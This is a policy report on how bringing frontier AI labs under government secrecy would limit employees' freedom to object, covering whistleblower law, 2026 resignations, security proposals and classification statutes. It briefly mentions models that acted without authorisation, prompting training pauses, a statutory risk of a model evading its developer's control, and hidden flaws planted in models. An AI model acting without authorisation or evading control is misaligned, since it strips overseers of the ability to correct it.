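# How classifying frontier AI work would change lab employees' freedom to object

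## What can frontier lab employees do today when they object?

Frontier AI labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff are ordinary private employees. Employment contracts, trade-secret law and a small number of whistleblower statutes determine what they may say about their work, and someone who oversteps usually risks losing their job or being sued. If a government contract, a security order or a state-run project made the work classified, different laws would apply, and the same disclosure could lead to prison.

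Objection here means arguing inside the organisation, refusing work, leaving, or telling outsiders. Refusing and leaving restrain a company because few people can train or test a frontier model. A lab that loses enough of them falls behind its rivals, so its leaders have a reason to make concessions before that happens. Telling outsiders helps because regulators and journalists cannot act on a danger they don't know about. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging an AI system's risks often takes deep familiarity with that system, while government agencies are short of technical staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert working group, lists whistleblower protections among the key instruments of transparency.

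Arguing internally requires the least sacrifice of the four options and is probably the most common. Much of its force comes from the other three, because a manager who overrules a worried researcher knows that the researcher may then decline the task, resign or call a regulator. In this report, "insider check" means the limit that employees' ability to object places on what leaders can do.

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret, so that only approved people may see it and disclosing it can be a crime. A security clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see only the secrets that an assigned task requires, so an engineer cleared to run cyber tests on one model would have no right to read a colleague's results on another. The threat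 of prosecution mostly limits what employees can tell outsiders, but the need-to-know rule also makes it harder to object inside the lab, because colleagues who aren't allowed to share their findings have less evidence for their arguments.

### Company contracts and the Right to Warn letter

The first restraint most lab employees meet is a contract. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later removed the non-disparagement terms that staff had felt pressed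 to sign to keep their equity.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill from the same year, quoted the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' weak obligations to share what they know.

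OpenAI employees tried another route in July 2024, filing a complaint under securities law. They alleged that the company made staff obtain its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. To bring safety into a securities case, they had to argue that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, employees would have had nothing to report if OpenAI had made no such commitments.

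Some employees also stay silent because they have misread their contracts or cannot tell what the contracts permit. One AI employee said in an anonymous survey that, as far as they knew, going to the government would have breached their confidentiality agreements. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) describes the same chilling effect on reports to federal agencies and Congress. Still, these agreements are private, and the usual penalty for breaking one is money. A company can also waive them, as OpenAI did under public pressure, but it cannot waive a government's classification rules.

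### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025 and addressed part of the letter's complaint. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, describes two levels of protection. Any employee under California employment law may report a suspected violation of law, which now includes violations of SB 53, such as a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. That definition could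 include anyone involved in information security or only part of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors are excluded altogether, although labs rely on them for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other safety tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrowing of eligibility to late amendments.

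A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI observes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a human directed. An engineer worried about an unfinished model would struggle to judge whether the danger meets this definition.

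A covered employee may take such a report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to the board. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is very little for a company of this size.

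SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an employee who thought a lawful federal programme was likely to cause a disaster could not report that activity as a catastrophic risk under the statute. SB 53 also lets companies redact their published safety documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A state statute cannot authorise anyone to release information that federal law makes secret.

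### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower statute is written for AI employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. A year later, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 showed no action since the bill was referred to committee that day. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still waiting for a vote in late August, when Sayidali and colleagues surveyed the proposals. If the text does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one, in which Democrats will hold the majority, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress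 to set AI safety standards*.

The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It would protect contractors and former staff as well as current employees. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or any failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could take these reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or people inside the company with authority over the problem. A worker who won a case would get the job back, with double back pay and damages, and workers could not sign these rights away in a contract.

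If the Labor Department did not rule on a complaint within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court. That option matters because investigations can take years. The department spent nearly four years investigating a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, according to Wilson and colleagues.

The U.S. Senate bill does not use the words "classified information". It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and it is unlawful to give classified material to someone not authorised to receive it. So a cleared employee (someone at a private company who holds a security clearance for the job) could report a danger to national security under the bill only by finding a lawful way to do it, and the bill does not create one. Any protection such an employee has comes from other federal law, which a later section covers.

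Employees have less legal protection for refusing work than for reporting concerns about it. State whistleblower laws commonly protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and aviation workers may refuse tasks they reasonably believe violate safety rules. The federal bill protects people who provide information or assist an investigation, but it has no clause on refusal. If a researcher refuses lawful work because she thinks it is dangerous, whether she keeps her job depends on how much the company wants to keep her.

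### Autumn 2026

The best-known objections of autumn 2026 went straight to the public, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists as a protected recipient. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race to get there first. Coxon argued that the safety work could not withstand the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

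Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. These replies matter more to the question of secrecy than the resignation does, because current employees were judging whether their employer's central safety problem was on track, and in a classified programme such judgments could themselves be secret.

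Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) about two weeks after leaving. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. A departure like his withdraws labour from the company and, if the employee is free to use what he knows in his next job, also moves expertise outside it.

David Robinson criticized OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, and Robinson argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems do. He also said the company's culture was broken, and repeated this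 on the radio a week later, in Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the essay and the company's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Because both were public, readers could weigh the criticism against the reply.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He thinks these reasons no longer suffice, because safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds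 AI meant to be safe by design, and he writes that groups like it need people. His advice also has a drawback, because each person who takes it stops arguing inside the company, and those who remain may be the least inclined to object.

None of these people committed a crime by saying what they are reported to have said. Coxon could describe his colleagues' state of mind at two rival companies. Hubinger could disclose that a plan did not exist. Robinson could explain how OpenAI prepares its launches and criticise the result, and Benton could discuss security incidents at his former employer and its main competitor. Bengio, an outsider, did not need permission to urge a walkout. The law is stricter about giving away model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training methods, but none of them did so, as far as the published accounts show.

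### Fired, sued or ignored

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a whistleblower who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or in a court filing under seal, but not to one who tells the press or the public. A finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, as Wilson and colleagues argue, but the technical evidence behind it could well be, so employees who warn the public tend to leave that evidence out. Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for trade-secret theft, though the offence requires intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, which fits a safety warning poorly.

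Dismissal is the more likely danger. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that the reporting on Robinson's exit did not link it to those dismissals. Outsiders already have difficulty telling a leak inquiry from a reprisal, even when no classified material is involved.

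Objecting may also change nothing. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and company heads themselves called for a slowdown. In July more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan partly credits such concerns for the decision by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But the incidents alone might have forced a pause, and on August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

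## Who wants to bring frontier labs under state secrecy, and how far has it gone?

The employees who spoke out in autumn 2026 worked for companies that decide what to keep confidential. Some researchers, a congressional commission and parts of the US government want the state to make some or all of those decisions instead, mainly because they fear foreign governments will steal the technology. Under the mildest proposals, the government would help companies with locks and background checks. The most ambitious would move the leading researchers into a single government project.

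By early December 2026 the US government had a secret process for judging new models, and it had reportedly held some of them back without telling the public. It had not taken over a frontier lab or classified all of a lab's work.

### Four degrees of state control

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who decides what is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab with government-grade security | The company | The company, which guards its secrets with government help or to a government standard |
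| Private lab with classified contracts | The company | The contracting agency for the contract work, and the company for everything else |
| Licensed or partly state-owned lab | The company | Usually the company, though a regulator may keep its own tests and criteria secret |
| Single government project | The government, or a contractor that runs the project for it | The government |

For an employee who wants to object, who decides what is secret matters more than who pays the salary. If only the company has declared information confidential, an employee who reveals it will usually face dismissal or a lawsuit, even though a lab with government-grade security may have armed guards and constant monitoring. On a classified contract, which is a government contract that requires access to classified information, an employee of the same company could go to prison for revealing that information.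 During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory worked under a University of California contract, but the Army controlled what they could tell anyone.

Government ownership doesn't make research secret either. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and Intel's engineers did not find their work classified as a result. Government stakes in frontier labs have so far only been discussed. A government that held shares could press a lab's managers for tighter secrecy, but it would still have to use the classification rules (covered in the next section) to make a disclosure criminal.

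A company can fit more than one of these descriptions. OpenAI is privately owned, has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, and delayed the full launch of a model in June 2026 at the government's request, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two of its engineers could therefore work under quite different secrecy rules.

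### The espionage argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that within a few years companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thought its successors would decide the military competition between the United States and China.

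A spy could steal a lab's model weights, which would provide a finished model, or what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that make training work. He wanted the secrets protected first, because labs were already developing the ideas that AGI would depend on. He estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Employees can leave with these ideas in their heads, so protecting the ideas means controlling people as well as computers.

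Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and little separation between teams. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, yet at the time it put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. By his reading, a lab would need level 3 to keep out a state like North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable governments. He also cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google.

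He predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about mid-2026. It is hard to tell whether they did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, relays estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. Theft would help explain such a small gap, but Chinese companies also do their own research. They can also train models on the answers that American models give to ordinary users (distillation), which controls on a lab's staff would not prevent.

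Aschenbrenner proposed that all researchers work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. They would need security clearances and would undergo regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. Managers would strictly divide information between teams, and staff would have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He argued that companies could not do this alone, partly because only the government can threaten people with prison for leaking. An unnamed security expert he consulted thought that even a crash effort by a private lab would probably fail to protect its model weights if stealing them became China's top priority.

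These measures would make it harder for employees to act as a check on their lab. A researcher who is not free to leave can't threaten to resign, and one who sees only her own team's results will find it harder to win an internal argument about the whole system. However, Aschenbrenner did not present the measures as a trade-off with safety. He thought a lead of one or two years over China would leave time to make superintelligence safe, and a lead of one or two months would not. An employee who accepts that reasoning could support strict secrecy out of concern for safety.

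OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He also says the company told him that a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. If the brainstorming document had contained classified information, he could have been prosecuted as well as fired.

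Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, also argued for much tighter security in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*. It counted lab employees among the main weak points, partly because a hostile government can pressure people whose relatives live within its reach. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the danger that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage. US government guidance treats disgruntlement as one possible warning sign. A researcher who tells her managers that the company is behaving recklessly may well look disgruntled, so a badly run insider-threat programme could end up investigating the employees whose objections are supposed to act as a check on the company.

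Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have every reason to keep China out. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, attributes this view to the labs and their lobbyists, innovation-focused policymakers and some conservatives. The article objects that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI improves within months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo explains why the companies' own incentives fall short. If a foreign government planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

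Some of the demand comes from AI companies themselves. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites their requests that President Trump confront industrial espionage and make it easier to work with national security agencies. A company can want the government's intelligence about hackers but not its control over what staff may publish, although accepting the intelligence may make that control harder to refuse.

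### Securing a lab without taking it over

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, compared four ways to improve security while leaving labs in private hands. They studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry.

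Under their strictest model, Congress would pass a law requiring developers of high-risk AI to meet security standards strict enough to protect against foreign states. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, try to break into the companies' systems and suspend the operations of those that failed to comply. A less demanding model would make good security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, so it would cover only companies that want that business. Companies could also set up their own certification scheme or accept government help, including with vetting staff.

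Mitch and colleagues judge that the mandatory model would give the most security and burden the industry most, while voluntary cooperation would give the least security and impose no burden. These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. Only the mandatory model, as they outline it, includes whistleblower reporting and protections. A regulator that inspects a company needs employees to report what the inspections miss. More state control over a lab can therefore give employees a better way to object, if that control comes through regulation rather than classification.

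*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to licensing. Within six months, federal agencies and the national laboratories would set and publish hazard levels for AI, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by danger. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and each would have its own required safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement that borrows from the Pentagon's practice of placing inspectors in its contractors' factories and from federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. A worried engineer could approach an examiner, who would not report to her managers.

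A July 2026 article in War on the Rocks also calls for a body with real authority, but for a different reason. It argues that sudden, unpredictable restrictions on American models push customers towards Chinese ones. A licensing body set up to solve that problem would need to make clear, quick decisions, and it might give employees no role.

Other proposals focus on the president's powers or on the workforce. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) starts from the premise that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If a president accepted that, a lab's owners would no longer have the final say on how closely to guard their work. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people who hold clearances, argues that a secure AI programme is impossible without cleared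 staff to develop, test and monitor the systems. The site has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but many specialists without that interest also believe that security depends on vetting people.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. Its specific proposals were more conventional than the original Manhattan Project. The government would get broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and AI equipment would get the highest priority rating in defence procurement. Staff could have stayed with their private employers under that plan, but the commission did not say how much of their work would become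 secret.

In a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start an AGI project by about 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. He did not think this had to mean nationalization, which in this report means government ownership or direct control of a company or its main work. He thought the labs might become something like defence contractors, or might agree to merge their efforts under so much pressure that the agreement might not really be voluntary.

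Merging the labs into a single project would give researchers less leverage when they resign. The project's leaders would still need their skills, but a researcher who left would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work, and her departure wouldn't strengthen a domestic rival.

The closest existing programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories to apply AI to scientific research. In June 2026 President Trump directed the department to also use the programme to develop AI for national security missions, partly through partnerships with private companies. It has not merged the frontier labs or moved their staff into the government.

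### What the government did in 2026

The main public measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA, the US agency for electronic eavesdropping and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

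The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company can also help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

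The benchmarks are secret even though the models belong to private companies. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so an employee could learn something classified about a model she built. She might be free to describe the company's tests but not the government's, even if the government's were more alarming. The order also attaches "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements to the government's access, and the wording could cover government testers, company staff or both.

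The agreed framework might settle that question, but the administration has not published it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives August 1 as the deadline, and the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An unpublished document is not necessarily classified. The penalty for discussing the framework depends on whether it is, and an employee who has seen it may have no easy way to find out.

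In an article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, Adam Conner calls the system voluntary in name only. His main evidence is the order of events. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate with the government, which is its customer. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, took the voluntary status more literally and warned that major developers might decline to take part.

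In August, an NSA official said there were many conversations with the companies that make frontier models, but he would not name them or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system (Defense One, 2026). On December 6, the news site Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them. The article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), also said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

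VandeHei does not name the models or give the legal basis for stopping them, so it's unclear whether the companies received orders or gave way to requests. He calls the arrangement smart and proactive. But the public can't tell whether a company held a model back out of caution or because the government stopped it, though employees may know. Hidden review could help employees in one way, because NSA testers who have already examined a model are well placed to understand a warning about it. California's SB 53 protects qualifying reports to a federal authority, which probably includes the NSA.

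Trump also chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead what Axios calls his "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. The appointment places AI policy with an official whose agencies work mostly in secret, though it does not itself classify any lab's research. Clayton may be more inclined than a civilian regulator to classify a dangerous finding.

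### The measures that reach employees

On June 5, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, and it called for a classified annex within 90 days. It also gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop security partnerships with "willing" private companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies can decline, but if one accepts, the government could investigate its employees' backgrounds.

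Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July, describes how such vetting might work. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would face questions about their contacts with certain foreign countries. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. For them, the company could borrow the government's security clearance standards, including financial vulnerability, and keep checking after they were hired. This sensibly matches the burden to the risk, but many of the people under the heavier checks would be those who test for dangerous capabilities, and they hold the evidence outsiders would most need if something went wrong.

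California law makes it harder to vet employees secretly. An employer that commissions certain background reports from an outside investigator must tell the employee, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would protect the government's sources, but a researcher who lost access to a project shortly after criticising it might never learn whether the cause was a foreign contact or the criticism.

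Foreign staff are the most exposed. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology figures cited by Just Security. The June export controls led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from the affected models until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from all frontier models, but industry objections reportedly kept the ban out of the executive order, and it remains only an idea. Even so, a foreign researcher now knows that the government can end her access to her own work at short notice, and she may think harder before criticising a government programme in public.

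NSPM-11 could also limit what employees can achieve by persuading their employer. It tells the agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, prevent its use, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. Employees could still convince their managers that a military use of the company's model was dangerous, but if the contract barred the company from disabling the model, the managers could no longer switch it off in response.

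The memorandum also directs agencies to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems when needed. It does not specify whether lab employees may join. If they can, some would split their time between a company where they can discuss their research and government work they cannot mention to colleagues.

None of these published measures requires frontier lab employees in general to hold a security clearance. The NSA is considering a step in that direction by requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, but Geo News reports that it is unclear whether this would be a formal rule or who would enforce it.

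## How can a private company's AI research become legally secret?

The NSA's idea of requiring clearances for cryptography research has a legal problem, because a clearance lets someone see the government's secrets and this research belongs to private companies. Official secrecy in the United States mostly covers information that the government owns or has paid for, but a few statutes reach further. A Congressional Research Service survey (2003) listed patent secrecy, the Atomic Energy Act and export regulations as federal controls on scientific information that private researchers generate. Companies may also keep quiet because an official asks them to, as the largest labs reportedly did in autumn 2026.

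### Executive Order 13526

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for classifying information. It lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also concern one of eight listed subjects, which include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

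Much of a frontier lab's research would meet the conditions on subject and damage, but not the one on ownership. For example, if a lab with no government funding or data found a training method that would help a hostile army, an official could not classify the method under the order, even if certain that publishing it would do grave harm.

President Carter's 1978 order made the point more plainly, in a passage quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Officials could not classify the product of non-government research until the government acquired "a proprietary interest" in it, unless it revealed classified information the researcher had already received. The 2009 order's prohibitions don't repeat that sentence, so private researchers now rely on the ownership condition. NASA applies this condition in its *Proprietary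 information* rule. When NASA rejects a company's proposal but thinks the contents would deserve classification if they were under government jurisdiction, it tells the company why protecting them would be appropriate.

The government can classify research that a company does under a federal contract. The federal rules for contractors in the eCFR (2020), the online code of federal regulations, cover classified information that contractors develop as well as information that agencies give them. If the Defense Department pays a lab to train a code-breaking model, for example, an official can classify the results because the lab produced them for the government. Under the contractor marking rules in the eCFR, an engineer who then paraphrases a classified test result in a new document must mark that document to match, without waiting for an official to make a new decision. Research could also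 become classifiable if the government bought the rights to a model or method. An ordinary subscription probably wouldn't have that effect, because the company would still own the product.

The order does not define "control", so its meaning is open to dispute. When a company lends the NSA an unreleased model for testing, the NSA's results are government information, but the model still belongs to the company. An administration might argue that the test's nondisclosure terms put the model under government control. The company could reply that lending a copy does not give the government control of the original. A president could also rewrite the order without Congress and drop the ownership condition, just as Obama replaced the previous order. Such an order probably could not silence a company with no government ties, because no statute would support the restriction on its speech.

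The order's penalties, which range from a reprimand to loss of access to classified information, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. A lab employee who has never worked on a government project, and whose employer has no government contract, falls outside that list. If a friend at another lab mentions a classified result to her, no agency can discipline her under the order, but the criminal laws on disclosure don't require her to have signed anything.

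The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials who knowingly or negligently classify information in violation of the order face the same penalties as people who leak. But the ban depends on the official's purpose, so a report showing that a military AI system broke the law could still be properly classified if it also described how to defeat the system. The order also gives employees no right they could enforce in court.

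Someone who thinks a classification is improper can challenge it inside the government. The agency must provide review by an impartial official or panel and must not punish the person for asking. The person can then appeal to an interagency panel. If that panel rules against the agency, the agency's head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. This procedure could correct a bad decision, but it is poorly suited to urgent warnings. Only "authorized holders" can use it, meaning people who have been cleared, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. A researcher whose own discovery became classified would have to accept the secrecy rules before she could use the procedure to challenge the classification.

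### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act covers a narrower subject but has no ownership condition. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a bomb or reactor), or the use of that material to produce energy. The data stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. The encyclopedia entry *Born secret* traces the idea that information can be secret from its creation to the 1946 version of the Act, and notes that it applied regardless of who developed the technology. A physicist working alone could therefore create secret information by writing down a correct idea.

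The government tested this theory in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used unclassified sources to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) pointed out that under its theory, the government had to show only that the information fit the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government.

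Federal district judge Warren sided with the government in his March 28 opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The Atomic Energy Act forbade anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counted as disclosure and that the defendants had such reason. He accepted that some of the material was already public and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But it contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

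In his main argument, the judge compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but someone could later correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He ruled only after a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship had failed, according to a press report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

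No higher court decided whether Warren was right. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up its case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine ran the article in November, according to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Parker thinks Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent, but it is a weak one because it is the unreviewed opinion of a single trial judge.

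Restricted Data does not cover AI research in general, and Congress would have to pass a new law to give model weights or training methods the same status. But the existing category could still apply to some AI testing. If a red-teamer gets a model to work out an accurate and still-secret feature of a nuclear bomb design, she may possess Restricted Data, even if she has no clearance, her employer has no government contract, and the model was trained only on public texts. She could probably say publicly that the model is dangerous, but she could not safely publish the transcript that proves it.

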